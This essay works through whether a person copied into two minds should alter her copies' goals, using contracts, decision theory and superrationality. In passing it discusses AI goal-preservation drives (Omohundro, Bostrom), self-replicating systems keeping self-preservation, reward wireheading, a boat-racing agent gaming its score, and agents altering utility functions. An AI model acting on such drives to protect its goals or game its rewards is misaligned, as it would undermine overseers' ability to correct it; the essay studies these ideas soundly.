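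A more serious challenge comes from economists who think that rational people could write much better contracts. Hart explains a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole for cases in which both parties know a fact that the court doesn't. One party states the fact, and the other may challenge it. A challenge leads to a fine and then to a test, in which the first party receives an offer that only a liar would accept. Knowing this, the first party tells the truth. The scheme would not work for the advice, because the woman in the blue room doesn't know how hard the other one thought. But Hart mentions other schemes for facts that only one party learns, which work if the parties had the same information when they signed. Nora's copies meet this condition especially well, since they were one person when she signed.

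Hart knows of no case of people using the Maskin and Tirole scheme, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. If Nora's copies were more rational than ordinary people, contracts might do more for them than for us. According to *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, most economists who study incomplete contracts assume that drafting and enforcing them is costly, and don't explain from first principles why contracts take the forms they do. So their work doesn't prove that no contract could cover the evening's thought.

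There are still reasons to doubt it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a case in which a contract works perfectly although one party has private information about a project's costs. The other party sells her the project for a fixed sum, and because she keeps all the proceeds, she has every reason to run it well. This works only if she doesn't mind risk and has enough money. A woman with square-root utility does mind risk, since she prefers 50 units for sure to an even chance of 100 or nothing, and neither woman has more than 50 units to pay with. In any case, the proceeds of good advice are improvements in the other woman's life, which the adviser can't collect.

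### The same sentence in a contract and in a mind

Nora could try to handle unforeseen events with a single clause: "Each of us shall do whatever is best for both of us on average." This covers fires, wells, diseases and advice without her having to predict any of them. But to enforce it, a court would have to work out what each woman knew, how much she lost by her choices, and how much they helped the other.

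If the machine writes the same sentence into the women's minds, no court has to do this work, because the woman in the red room knows how tired she is and whether she is really thinking about the other woman's job. This is the main advantage of a changed goal over a contract, and it would remain even if Nora could predict every situation her copies would face.

A new goal can have gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people write for AI systems go wrong for much the same reasons as contracts. In their example, a system that OpenAI trained to score points in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling round the targets without finishing the race. Similarly, if Nora wrote "keep both our bank balances high", her copies might never spend any money. Her task is easier than describing human welfare from scratch, because both women already know what is good for a woman like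 Nora. She only has to change whose welfare they care about, though she still has to decide which goal to install.

Nora can leave her copies selfish where she can foresee their choices and someone else can verify them. Precommitment is enough to protect the equal split, the payment after a fire and the supply of clean water. The case for changing the copies' goals rests on the other choices, especially those that no trustee or court could check, and its strength depends on how many there are.

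If Nora weights the two women equally, she gains (g − c)/2 each time one of them gives up c to bring the other g. For the evening's advice, this is half a unit. If changing the women's goals loses Nora 3 more units of value than a contract would, it is worth doing only if there will be more than six such occasions. The women could have six in a week if they run a workshop together, but they may have none if they move to different continents and never write to each other.

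## Two copies who each can give or keep

Nora would not have to change her copies' goals if two selfish women had their own reasons to help each other, and they may have such reasons when both have a choice to make. In the fight over the estate, each woman assumed that her choice was no evidence of the other's. But the two had a single mind until the night before, so if one decides to fight, she has some evidence that the other is deciding to fight too.

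Dai's choice between one unit for oneself and two for the other copy can test this idea, if both women now face it. They choose at the same time, in separate rooms, and neither can find out what the other does. A woman who keeps gets 1 unit from her own choice, and she gets 2 more if the other woman gives. Her pleasure comes to:

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | 2 | 0 |
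| She keeps | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing one option whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both choose it than if neither does. Each woman gets one more unit by keeping, 3 instead of 2 if the other gives and 1 instead of 0 if the other keeps. But they get 2 each if both give and only 1 each if both keep. With equal weights, Nora values the outcome at 2 if both give, 1.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does.

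### When giving pays a selfish copy

Under causal decision theory, the woman in the red room can estimate how likely the other woman is to give, but she must use the same probability for both of her options. If that probability is q, she expects 2q units from giving and 1 + 2q from keeping, so keeping is always better by one unit. She can reason this way and still be sure that the other woman will do as she does. She then expects both of them to keep, and expects to get one unit herself.

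Under evidential decision theory, she asks how likely the other woman is to give if she gives herself, and how likely if she keeps. Let p be the probability that the other woman chooses as she does, whichever option she takes. Her expected pleasure is then

giving: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

keeping: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Giving is better when 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, that is, when p is greater than 3/4. If p is 0.9, she expects 1.8 from giving and 1.2 from keeping. If p is 0.6, she expects 1.2 from giving and 1.8 from keeping.

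For a gift that costs the giver c and brings the other woman g, the same steps give the condition

(2p − 1)g > c

If Nora weights the two women equally, she wants each to give whenever g is greater than c. A selfish copy who reasons evidentially acts as Nora wishes if p is 1, and never gives if p is 1/2. If p is between those values, she gives only if g is larger than Nora would require.

Decision theorists often use a version with much more extreme payoffs. In the *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent and a twin who reasons in the same way each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating costs $1,000 and brings the other player $1,000,000, so it is the better choice if p is even a little above 0.5. Dai's payoffs require a much higher p.

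It is easy to overestimate p. Two strangers who each keep 95 percent of the time for unrelated reasons do the same thing in about 90 percent of games, but neither can make the other more likely to give by giving herself. Each would expect 0.1 from giving and 1.1 from keeping. The case for giving therefore requires the women's choices to agree because the same reasoning produces both, so that if one woman's reasoning had led her to give, the other's would have too.

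### Superrational players

The philosophers' twins are imaginary, but in 1983 Douglas Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty of his friends (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*). Each friend sent him a single choice, C to cooperate or D to defect, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. In each game, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Hofstadter told his friends to think only of their own winnings. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

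Hofstadter thought C was the rational choice even for a player who cared only about her own money. He compared the problem to dividing 507 by 13. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles which letter to send, all the players who reason well will send the same one. Each of them can then compare the $57 she gets if they all send C with the $19 she gets if they all send D, and choose C. He called players superrational if they reason like this and expect one another to do the same.

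Hofstadter used another comparison to answer people who thought this sounded like magic. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the other children's envelopes contain, but she doesn't imagine that the figures inside are changing. For the same reason, he thought, a player should cooperate even if the others' sealed answers are already on her desk.

Fourteen of the friends defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. One of the cooperators had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to name him as a defector. So even clever people in identical positions don't necessarily reason alike. Nora's copies are much more likely to reason alike, because they share habits of thought and a lifetime of memories.

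But the players' similarity does not settle which letter they should send. A causal reasoner can accept the comparison with arithmetic and conclude that all good reasoners will correctly choose D and get $19 each. To choose C, a player has to treat everyone's answer as hers to choose, and pick the one she would prefer everyone to give. Fourny (2017) proves that Hofstadter's solutions to symmetric games, in which all players face the same choice, meet two conditions that the game theorists Halpern and Pass set for players who believe that their strategies depend on one another. This supports superrational play for people who have that belief, but a causal reasoner doesn't have it.

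The essay *Can you control the past?* describes a computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it perfectly, put the two copies far apart and give them exactly the same inputs. If one copy writes a sentence on a whiteboard, the other writes the same sentence. Each can take $1,000 for itself or send the other $1,000,000. Because they will choose alike, either both get $1,000 or both get $1,000,000. A causal reasoner who is 99 percent sure that the other copy will take the money expects $11,000 from taking and $10,000 from sending. But if this reasoner did send the million, the other copy would certainly send one too, and the reasoner would receive $1,000,000.

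One reader of *Can you control the past?* objected that only one outcome was ever possible. The program already existed when the authorities copied it, so if both copies took the money, any claim that begins "if you had sent it" assumes a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The objection is fair, but it isn't a reason to take the money. A causal reasoner also has to imagine the option the program won't take, as does anyone else choosing in a deterministic world.

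### Beliefs that come true if both copies hold them

Armstrong explains the connection through what the two agents believe about each other. He uses the term "linking" for a restriction on which combinations of choices they could make, and he calls a linking self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Suppose both women believe that they will choose alike. Each expects 2 from giving and 1 from keeping, so both give and the belief comes true. If both believe that they will choose differently, each expects 3 from keeping and 0 from giving, so both keep and the belief turns out to be false.

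The causal reasoner's belief, that the other woman will choose as if the two decisions were independent, also comes true if both women hold it. Both then keep, and each gets 1. Two selfish women could therefore go on treating their decisions as either linked or independent without finding evidence against their view, although treating them as linked brings each woman twice as much pleasure. Under Armstrong's theory, an agent treats her decision as linked to another agent's if that belief would confirm itself and the other agent would do the same. She would be foolish to give to a causal reasoner, who would keep.

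Nora can decide in advance which habit her copies will have. Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearer to cooperate with everyone else who bears it. An agent who counts only what she causes would decline the brand, but an ancestor of all the agents would want every one of them to take it. Nora is such an ancestor. Any change she makes to her mind before the fork will affect both women's choices, so even if she reasons causally, she has a causal reason to make them reason as linked agents. Doing so raises her value in this game from 1 to 2, and both women remain entirely selfish.

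If Nora is a causal reasoner, it matters when she improves herself. According to another reader of *Can you control the past?*, a causal reasoner who improves herself will still ignore any correlations that existed before the change. If the machine had already copied Nora last month, nothing she did tonight could affect that copy, so she would see no reason to have tomorrow's women give to it, however closely it resembled them.

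Linked choices also prevent Nora from getting the outcome she most wants if she has a favourite. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, she would again like only the woman in the blue room to give, which is now worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to her. If the women choose alike, she can get at most 2.

### When nothing can come back

The link makes no difference in Dai's original case, where only the woman in the red room has a choice. The other woman has nothing to give, so the chooser gets 0 if she gives and 1 if she keeps, however alike their minds are. Armstrong gives a similar example. A philosopher bets on whether the universe is small and contains only one philosopher like him, or vast and contains a trillion trillion of them. He knows that in the vast universe the others would all bet as he does. If he is selfish, he ignores this because he gains nothing from their winnings, and he bets at even odds.

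It doesn't matter that each woman knows the colour of her walls. *Can you control the past?* allows for copies with hats of different colours, and argues that they should still cooperate if their choices are correlated closely enough. But cooperation can fail when their positions give them different things to offer. Say the woman in the red room can give up 1 unit to bring the other 2, but the woman in the blue room can give up 1 to bring the other only half a unit. Even if the two were certain to choose alike, the woman in the red room would get 0.5 if both gave and 1 if both kept, so she keeps. Nora would have liked the woman in the red room to give and the woman in the blue room to keep, which would leave the woman in the red room with nothing.

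Both agents may also be able to gain in several ways. Armstrong points out that agents who are not identical can disagree about who should get most of the benefit and then have to negotiate, which is hard from separate rooms. Identical agents avoid this problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy.

The link also gives a woman no reason to give once she has seen what the other did. If she knows that the other gave, she gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving, and her choice can't be evidence about something she already knows. The link still matters if she knows that the other has chosen but not what she chose, as with Hofstadter's sealed envelopes. It therefore works best for choices that nobody can observe, which are the ones Nora's court could not police. Suppose each woman regularly needs an evening's thought from the other. Both then face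 the choice in the table, and if p is above 3/4, both will think hard even if they are selfish, so Nora has less need to change their goals. But if only one of them ever needs advice, the other will go back to giving vague answers.

### As the copies grow apart

The two women begin to differ as soon as they wake, and over the years they may come to reason quite differently. Let s be the probability that the same reasoning still produces both of their choices. Otherwise, the other woman decides for her own reasons and is equally likely to give or keep. The probability p that their choices match is then s + (1 − s)/2, so 2p − 1 = s. A selfish woman gives when sg > c, so if she can either keep one unit or give the other woman two, she gives only when s is above one half.

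If s starts at 1 and falls by 10% each month, it drops below one half in the seventh month. The rate is made up, but any other rate would give a similar pattern.

| Months after the fork | s | p | Gain to the other must exceed, if helping costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 12.5 |

With a copy-inclusive goal, the last column would be 1 in every row, because a woman who counts both copies' welfare helps no matter what the other does. She would help even if she were the only one with a choice.

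The selfish women might stop helping each other sooner than the table suggests. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Not pressing seems the obvious choice until a player wonders whether one of the others might waver, notices that she is now wavering herself, and concludes that all of them probably are. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought clever people would fall into it faster than slow ones. In the sixth month, a copy who is not quite sure that the other still accepts the argument for giving has to suppose that the other has the same worry about her. That lowers p, which by then is only slightly above 3/4.

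### Choosing as if she did not know which woman she is

A selfish copy could still give in the one-sided case if she used a different decision method. *Can you control the past?* tentatively suggests that a satisfactory decision theory needs something like the updateless approach, in which an agent chooses its policy from a position that "forgets" some of what it now knows. The woman in the red room could ignore the fact that she is the chooser, and do what she would have hoped the chooser would do when she still had an even chance of being either woman. She would then give. This method doesn't require the other woman to have a choice or the two women to be alike, so it works just as well after they diverge.

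It does require her to put aside something she knows to be true, and she is certain to get one unit less. The essay accepts that choosing policies this way can mean knowingly taking a lower payoff, but doesn't consider the objection decisive. Hofstadter met a similar complaint about another of his puzzles, in which a billion dollars goes to whichever of twenty people sends in a telegram, but only if exactly one of them does. He recommended that each person roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular face comes up. People asked why someone with a bad roll shouldn't send one anyway, since she otherwise has no chance of winning. He answered that anyone who would do this had never really decided to abide by the die. His answer explains what making such a decision means, but it gives someone who cares only about what she can still win no new reason to keep to it.

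### Still selfish, or sharing a goal under another name?

The woman who gives because of such a policy can say that her goal hasn't changed. It is still "what is good for me", and she has only evaluated it from an earlier point of view. The algebra makes this look doubtful. If she imagines that she had a probability of π₁ of being copy 1 and π₂ of being copy 2, the value of a policy to her is

π₁u₁ + π₂u₂

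This is the same as Nora's weighted sum, except that probabilities replace the weights. At even odds, the woman in the red room will make every trade-off between the two of them as if she cared about their average welfare. An observer who saw only her choices would say that she had a copy-inclusive goal.

Whom she helps also depends on how much she forgets. If she forgets only which copy she is, she helps her copies, but if she also forgot which person she was, the same reasoning would have her help strangers. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an agent that starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. If this agent returned to the values it had before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish. The policy for the two rooms amounts to returning only to the values she had just before she was copied,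 and selfishness alone doesn't explain why she should stop there. *Can you control the past?* admits that it is very unclear which position an agent should judge its policies from.

However, there is a good case that the policy leaves a woman as selfish as before, if "selfish" describes what a person hopes for. Two women can make the same choices and want different things. Suppose the device that carries the gift breaks down, and the unit comes back to the woman who sent it. She is pleased if she gave because of the policy, since she wanted the unit all along, but sorry if she gave because she cared about both of them.

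Some choices would also distinguish the policy from caring about both copies, at least if caring about both means adding up their welfare. Suppose each woman has 5 units, and they can each give up 1 to have the machine make a third woman, who would have 3. The total would rise from 10 to 11, so women who care about the total would agree. A woman who imagines an equal chance of being anyone in the lineage would expect about 3.7 units instead of 5, and refuse. But a woman who cared about the lineage's average welfare would refuse too, so the policy still matches one kind of copy-inclusive goal.

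The match is close enough that, when the lineage has a fixed size, Nora would be equally happy with a successor who has the new goal or one who follows the policy, provided the policy holds. She has to instil the policy before the fork, as she would a new goal. But the successor who follows the policy still wants the unit she is giving away and knows which room she is in, so she may one day ask why she should keep choosing as if she didn't know.

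## An ancestor who can change what her copies want

A selfish woman who helps her copy only by ignoring what she knows may one day stop ignoring it. If she cared about the copy's welfare as she does about her own, she would have nothing to ignore. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), the source of the argument about ems that Hanson answered, briefly argues for giving copies this concern before they exist. Shulman considers a person, A, who cares only about her own future selves, whom he calls her "copy-descendants", and not about her "copy-siblings", who come from the same ancestor as she does. If A makes two copies, B and C, who matter equally to her, Shulman argues that the outcome is "likely" to be best by her own preferences if B and C "care equally about one another". So even A would want to give her descendants a concern for their copy-siblings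 that she lacks herself.

Let Nora be A, the woman in the red room B, and the woman in the blue room C. Shulman's sentence leaves some steps unstated. In full, the argument might run:

1. Nora cares equally about how B and C fare, and about nobody else.
2. B and C will sometimes be able to help each other at a cost smaller than the benefit.
3. If they stay selfish, they will pass up some of these chances.
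4. If each cares as much about the other as about herself, they will take them.
5. Nora can give them this concern before the fork, and doing so costs less than the extra help is worth.
6. Therefore, by her own present standard, Nora should change what B and C will want.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is an assumption about Nora that doesn't hold for everybody. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the machine builds only one copy, so the answers don't show how many of them would care equally about two. If Nora cares about the copies unequally, the argument still works, but she should give both women her own weights instead of equal concern.

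The next two premises depend on how the women will live. Copies who never affect each other have no use for a shared goal. Contracts and linked choices can secure some help between selfish copies, so a shared goal is needed only for help that no court can check, from a woman who expects nothing back.

The fourth premise depends on what "care equally about one another" means. If B and C each care half as much about the other as about themselves, their concern is equal but too weak for Nora. B would give up 1 unit only if C gained more than 2, whereas Nora wants her to do it whenever C gains more than 1. Their concern can also be too strong. If each cares twice as much about the other as about herself, B will give up 1 unit to bring C 0.6, which Nora counts as a loss of 0.2. C will then send the 0.6 back, although only 0.36 will arrive, and both women will think each transfer did some good.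 Nora gets what she wants only if each woman values a unit for the other exactly as much as a unit for herself.

Even then, B will often put herself first. She feels her own toothache but only hears about C's, so she is usually the better judge of her own needs. She may also have doubts about C. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), systems that replicate themselves will usually still want to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'. Suppose B and C have one course of medicine, and one of them, equally likely to be either, will fall ill. The medicine is worth 30 units to whoever is ill, and the other woman could sell it for 2. If B keeps it, it will certainly go to the one who needs it, so it is worth 30. If C keeps it and has turned selfish, it is worth 16 on average, because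 half the time she will sell it. If B is 90 percent sure of C, leaving the medicine with C is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 16 = 28.6, so B keeps it herself, though an onlooker might take this for selfishness.

### The objection that rational agents protect their goals

Nora's plan seems to conflict with a well-known claim about rational agents. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goals as they are, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. Someone who wants to end malaria would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to malaria, since she would then do less to end it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the same reason and says it applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Both allow exceptions, but none of the four Bostrom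 lists involves a fork: an agent may change its goals to impress others, because others care what its goals are, because it has wishes about its own goals, or because storing part of a goal takes too many resources.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, a single agent acts and observes the result at each of infinitely many steps. Each action includes choosing the policy that the agent will follow at the next step, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent's utility is a sum of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step, with later steps counting for less.

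How such an agent changes itself depends on how it values the future. If it values each future step by the utility function it will have by then, it will rewrite that function so that everything scores 1, as a chess program might if it found a command that did this. If it uses its present function but wrongly assumes it will keep following its present policy, it sees no difference between altering itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "realistic" if it uses its present function and correctly predicts how its altered self will act.

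Their theorem about goal protection is for realistic agents. Let π₁ be the policy the agent starts with, πₜ the policy it is following at step t after any changes, and h the history up to then. Let Q₁(h, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after h, measured by the agent's original utility function and allowing for the effects of self-modification. If π₁ is optimal by this measure, then at every step

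Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

However the agent has modified itself, its next action is as good, by its original goal, as the one its original policy would have chosen. The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on the record of its modifications. It covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so the agent might still have a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach. The theorem also allows some changes, such as adopting a faster program that behaves in the same way. Everitt and colleagues state the result more strongly in their conclusions, where they write that such an agent "will not self-modify".

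The model has one agent and no copies, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a fork. But its reasoning can be applied to Nora, and it favours the change. She should value the future by what she cares about tonight, and correctly predict how B and C will act. In Dai's example, a selfish B is worth 0.5 to Nora, and a B who cares equally about both copies is worth 1. The agent in the theorem keeps its goal because that gets it more of what it wants, but Nora would get less by keeping hers.

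Nora must also avoid the chess program's mistake. If she judged the future by how well it satisfied B's and C's own goals, she could make them want only to wake up. Their goals would then be fully satisfied, even though C would still have a toothache.

### Leaving the words alone changes the goal

An agent with an impersonal goal can protect that goal by copying itself. Self-Aware Systems describes systems that make copies of themselves and spread them out, so that losing one matters less. This works for an agent that wants more paperclips because its copies will want more paperclips too. Copying doesn't protect a selfish goal in this way.

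Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, makes the point about two copies of a program whose goal is to gain resources. In a shared environment they optimise different utility functions, although their code is identical. Robert Miles commented that a line such as "maximise the resources that I have control over" isn't really a utility function until someone specifies which agent is running it. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function is already complete, so an agent that keeps it unchanged keeps the same goal. Nora's words don't work like this:

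| Who holds the goal | The words | What the holder ranks outcomes by |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, before the fork | "what is good for me" | ½u_B + ½u_C |
| B, unchanged | "what is good for me" | u_B |
| C, unchanged | "what is good for me" | u_C |
| B or C, changed | "what is good for both of us" | ½u_B + ½u_C |

The fork itself therefore makes the kind of change Omohundro expects agents to resist, and Nora can prevent it only by rewording her goal. On an ordinary night she has one successor, and "me" still refers to the same woman in the morning, so she has no reason to reword it.

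Nora wants certain women's lives to go well, and the sentence was only a convenient way of picking them out while there was only one such woman. Someone could object that the sentence is her real goal, so that a copy keeps that goal by looking after herself. But if Nora valued the sentence for its own sake, she would also be glad to see a stranger live by it.

Rewriting the words may be harder than it sounds, because a mind may not contain any such words. Chris van Merwijk, another commenter on Skalse's post, pointed out that a selfish goal doesn't need an explicit "me". Two identical worms will pursue different things just because their bodies are in different places. Nora's toothache bothers her because the nerves are hers, so the machine would have no pronoun to replace. It would have to make B care about a tooth she can't feel. Van Merwijk doubted that two human sociopaths could adopt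 an average of their goals without a significant change to their brain structure. The commenter he was answering, cousin_it, agreed that his own argument was mostly about idealised agents and not humans.

This is a bigger problem for a strictly selfish Nora than for most people. Parents are distressed by a child's toothache, so ordinary people can already care a great deal about pain they don't feel. For them, the machine might only need to direct some of that concern at one more person.

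### Which people the new goal should count

In the same discussion, cousin_it proposed that very smart agents who know they may have copies should adopt as their goal a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, weighting each by the probability of being that copy. If Nora expects to be B or C with equal probability, this is her own sum. But she still has to decide who counts as a copy.

Suppose the machine also made two women a year ago, and tonight's Nora is one of them. The other, her copy-sibling D, lives across town. D has the same face as Nora and the same memories up to last year, but Nora doesn't care about her. The table shows, for each goal Nora might give a woman, whom that woman would give up 1 unit to help if that person gained 2. The third column shows whether, if B later forks again, one of the resulting copies would help the other.

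| Goal | C | B's other copy, after a second fork | D | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is good for me" | no | no | no | no |
| "What is good for me and C" | yes | no | no | no |
| "What is good for everyone who remembers my childhood" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "What is good for everyone" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "What is good for everyone descended from Nora as she is tonight" | yes | yes | no | no |

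Only the last row matches what Nora wants. The second goal works for one fork, but "me" splits again at the next, and B's two copies will quarrel as B and C would have done. Those copies are also Nora's future selves, so she wants the new goal to cover them. The childhood goal reaches too far back. Each time B gives up 1 unit to bring D 2, Nora counts it as a loss of half a unit. The goal that counts everyone is the worst for Nora. Some stranger would nearly always gain more from a unit than B or C would lose, so B and C would give away most of what they had.

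The goal Nora would install is therefore copy-inclusive, not impersonal. It would make her copies more generous to one another than they would be if they were selfish, but outsiders would get no more from them than they would have gotten from Nora. If D forks as well, she will install a similar goal for her own descendants, and the two lineages will compete as Nora and D do now. Their common ancestor could have prevented this by making the same change a year ago, when D still counted as one of her future selves.

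### Two copies at 6 or three at 5

Nora must also decide whether the new goal is the women's total welfare or their average welfare. While there are only two women, the total is always twice the average, so both goals rank outcomes the same way. The rankings can differ once B can fork again. Suppose B and C can either live at a welfare of 6 each or make one more copy, in which case all three live at 5. The extra copy raises the total from 12 to 15 but lowers the average from 6 to 5, so the women will make it only if their goal is total welfare.

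Both rules can lead to results Nora would dislike. If n copies divide Nora's estate of 100 units equally, and welfare is again the square root of what a woman owns, each has a welfare of 10/√n and the total is 10√n.

| Copies | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

If forking costs nothing, copies who want to maximize their total welfare will keep forking until each has only a tiny share of the estate. Copies who want to maximize their average welfare would never fork if they had to split the estate. They would also see an advantage in the painless death of an unlucky copy, because if three copies have welfare of 6, 6 and 3, the death of the third raises the average from 5 to 6.

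Nora could also let each woman pass on her weight. If B forks, her two copies share B's half, so each has a weight of ¼ and C keeps ½. This fits an agent who expects to wake as B or C with equal chances, and who, if she turns out to be B, will face the same even chances at the next fork. It doesn't always agree with either of the other rules:

| Outcome | Total | Average | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
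| B and C at 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three copies at 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 9, B's two copies at 4 | 17 | 5.67 | 6.5 |

Shulman's argument doesn't settle which rule to use, because it implies only that Nora should pass on what she cares about. If she thinks of another copy as more life for her, like extra years, she should add. If she thinks of the copies as different ways her tomorrow might turn out, she should average or share the weights. Nora may not know which view she holds, since a selfish person who has never expected to fork has never had to decide. A mistake would be hard to correct afterwards, because B and C would judge it by the rule she had given them. If she is unsure, she could install the goal for two women and use a contract to limit further forks.

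### What might stop her

If the machine fails to change one of the women, it does little damage, because Nora's sum still rises whenever the other woman gives up one unit to send two. It would do much more damage if it broke something else, and Shulman expects that most experimental alterations to an emulation's software would leave it cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Suppose each woman will have 100 chances to give up 1 unit to give the other 2, and the change works nine times out of ten. It adds 90 units of welfare for each woman, on average. If ruining a mind destroys 10,000 units, the change isn't worth making unless the risk of ruin is below 0.9 percent.

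Shulman's remedy is for an ancestor to try different methods of education on thousands of copies, keep the ones that work, and use the best results as the template for the next generation. She could check the copies' loyalties with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. Nora should therefore change one mind, test it and then copy it, so that B and C start from the same tested state. But the minds she experiments on would also be her descendants, and she cares about them as she does about B and C. Shulman's method also relies on deleting the failures, a far greater sacrifice for a copy than giving up a unit of pleasure.

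Outsiders could also exploit the women's concern for each other. Suppose a kidnapper seizes C and will make her lose 40 units unless B pays a ransom. A selfish B would pay nothing, so a kidnapper who knew this would have no reason to ask her. If B cares equally about both of them, she will pay anything up to 40. Once C has been seized, Nora would agree with paying, but beforehand she would want everyone to believe that B never will. The best goal for B may therefore differ a little from Nora's own, which is one reason why Shulman was right to say only "likely". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) suggests that artificial agents might alter their goals for similar reasons, to become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. This works only if others can at least partly observe the goal. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might make keeping its commitments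 a final goal and let others verify this. Nora could give B a deep aversion to paying ransoms and let strangers inspect it. She should also give B some way to recognise C, because D could impersonate her.

Nora may not want B and C to be different from her. Bostrom's exceptions include agents with wishes about their own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate, and Nora might wish to stay as hard-headed as she is. She would have to weigh that wish, along with any value she places on leaving her copies free to choose, against the benefits of changing what they want.

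The change could do more damage to the argument if Nora cares about her successors because they resemble her. She might then care less about a changed B than about an unchanged one, which would reduce how much B's whole life matters to her. Suppose the change would raise each woman's expected lifetime welfare from 1,000 units to 1,050. If Nora's concern for changed copies is a fraction k of her concern for unchanged ones, she will make the change only if 1,050k is greater than 1,000, so k must be above about 0.95. If she cared 5 percent less about changed copies, she would leave them selfish.

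How plausible that loss is depends on the change she imagines. People who become parents often start to care about their child as much as about themselves, and few expect beforehand that this will make them partly a different person. If the change to B is like that, k may be close to 1. If B wakes up with no interest in anything Nora enjoyed, k could be much lower, but then the machine has changed B more than Shulman's argument requires.

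### Would B keep the new goal?

Suppose the change works, and the next morning someone offers B a pill that would make her selfish. She still has 100 chances to give up 1 unit to bring C 2. If she took the pill, she would keep her 100 units and C would miss out on 200. B judges this by her current goal, which counts both women equally, so she refuses, which is ordinary goal protection. Unlike Nora's old goal, B's new one refers to the same people no matter who holds it, so keeping its wording also keeps its meaning, even if she is copied again.

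An unchanged B would refuse the new goal just as firmly, unless the offer was to change both women together. So B's loyalty to her goal can't show that it was the right one to give her. Nora has to decide before the fork, by her own standard. Whether selfish copies might change themselves after reflecting on their situation is a separate question.

B may still lose the goal without choosing to. Shulman mentions the fear that copies will change their values as their experiences differ, and B will spend years feeling only her own pain. She might also have a reason to drop the goal. One of Bostrom's exceptions is an agent that discards part of its goal because the resources needed to store it are worth more than keeping it. If C emigrates and B can never affect her again, B could forget about C and lose almost nothing by her own standard.

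B might also judge her goal in a way that an ideal agent would not. *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that humans might decide a change in their values was a mistake and try to rewind them. B remembers being selfish and knows that a machine altered her overnight, so she may feel that her concern for C isn't really hers. If she rewinds her values to the evening before by restoring Nora's words, she will become selfish. But if she asks which outcomes she preferred that evening, she will remember wanting the two units to go to C, as she still does.

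## Three designs of selfish agent and which would keep themselves

A woman whose goal nobody edited before she was copied may also wonder which of her values to trust. She wakes in the red room caring only about herself, but she remembers an evening when she cared about both copies. Whether she has reason to return to her earlier values depends partly on how her selfishness works. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three ways to build a selfish agent and considers which would keep its own design.

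One example will do for all three designs. On a cold night, the machine builds Nora's two copies and leaves a single blanket in the red room. The blanket would add 1 unit to the welfare of the copy there. She can push it through a hatch to the copy in the blue room. That room is colder, so the blanket would add 3 units to that copy's welfare.

### An agent that values its own perceptions

An agent can judge outcomes by its own future perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward, a number it receives along with its observations. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it averages over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls this weighting the universal prior.

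If Nora has this design, she wants as much warmth as possible in her own future experience. In the evening she thinks she is equally likely to see red or blue, so she values the blanket at 0.5 if it stays and 1.5 if it moves. In the morning, the woman in the red room can look forward only to her own sensations, so she keeps the blanket. Dai raised the same reversal, in the choice between one unit and two, as an objection to this design.

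A perception agent would be as happy with a drug that made it feel warm while it froze as with actual warmth. One of Dai's readers said that he, by contrast, wants there to be real ducks in a pond near his childhood home. If he only wanted to believe in them, he said, he could take a drug.

### An agent with a description of one person in its goal

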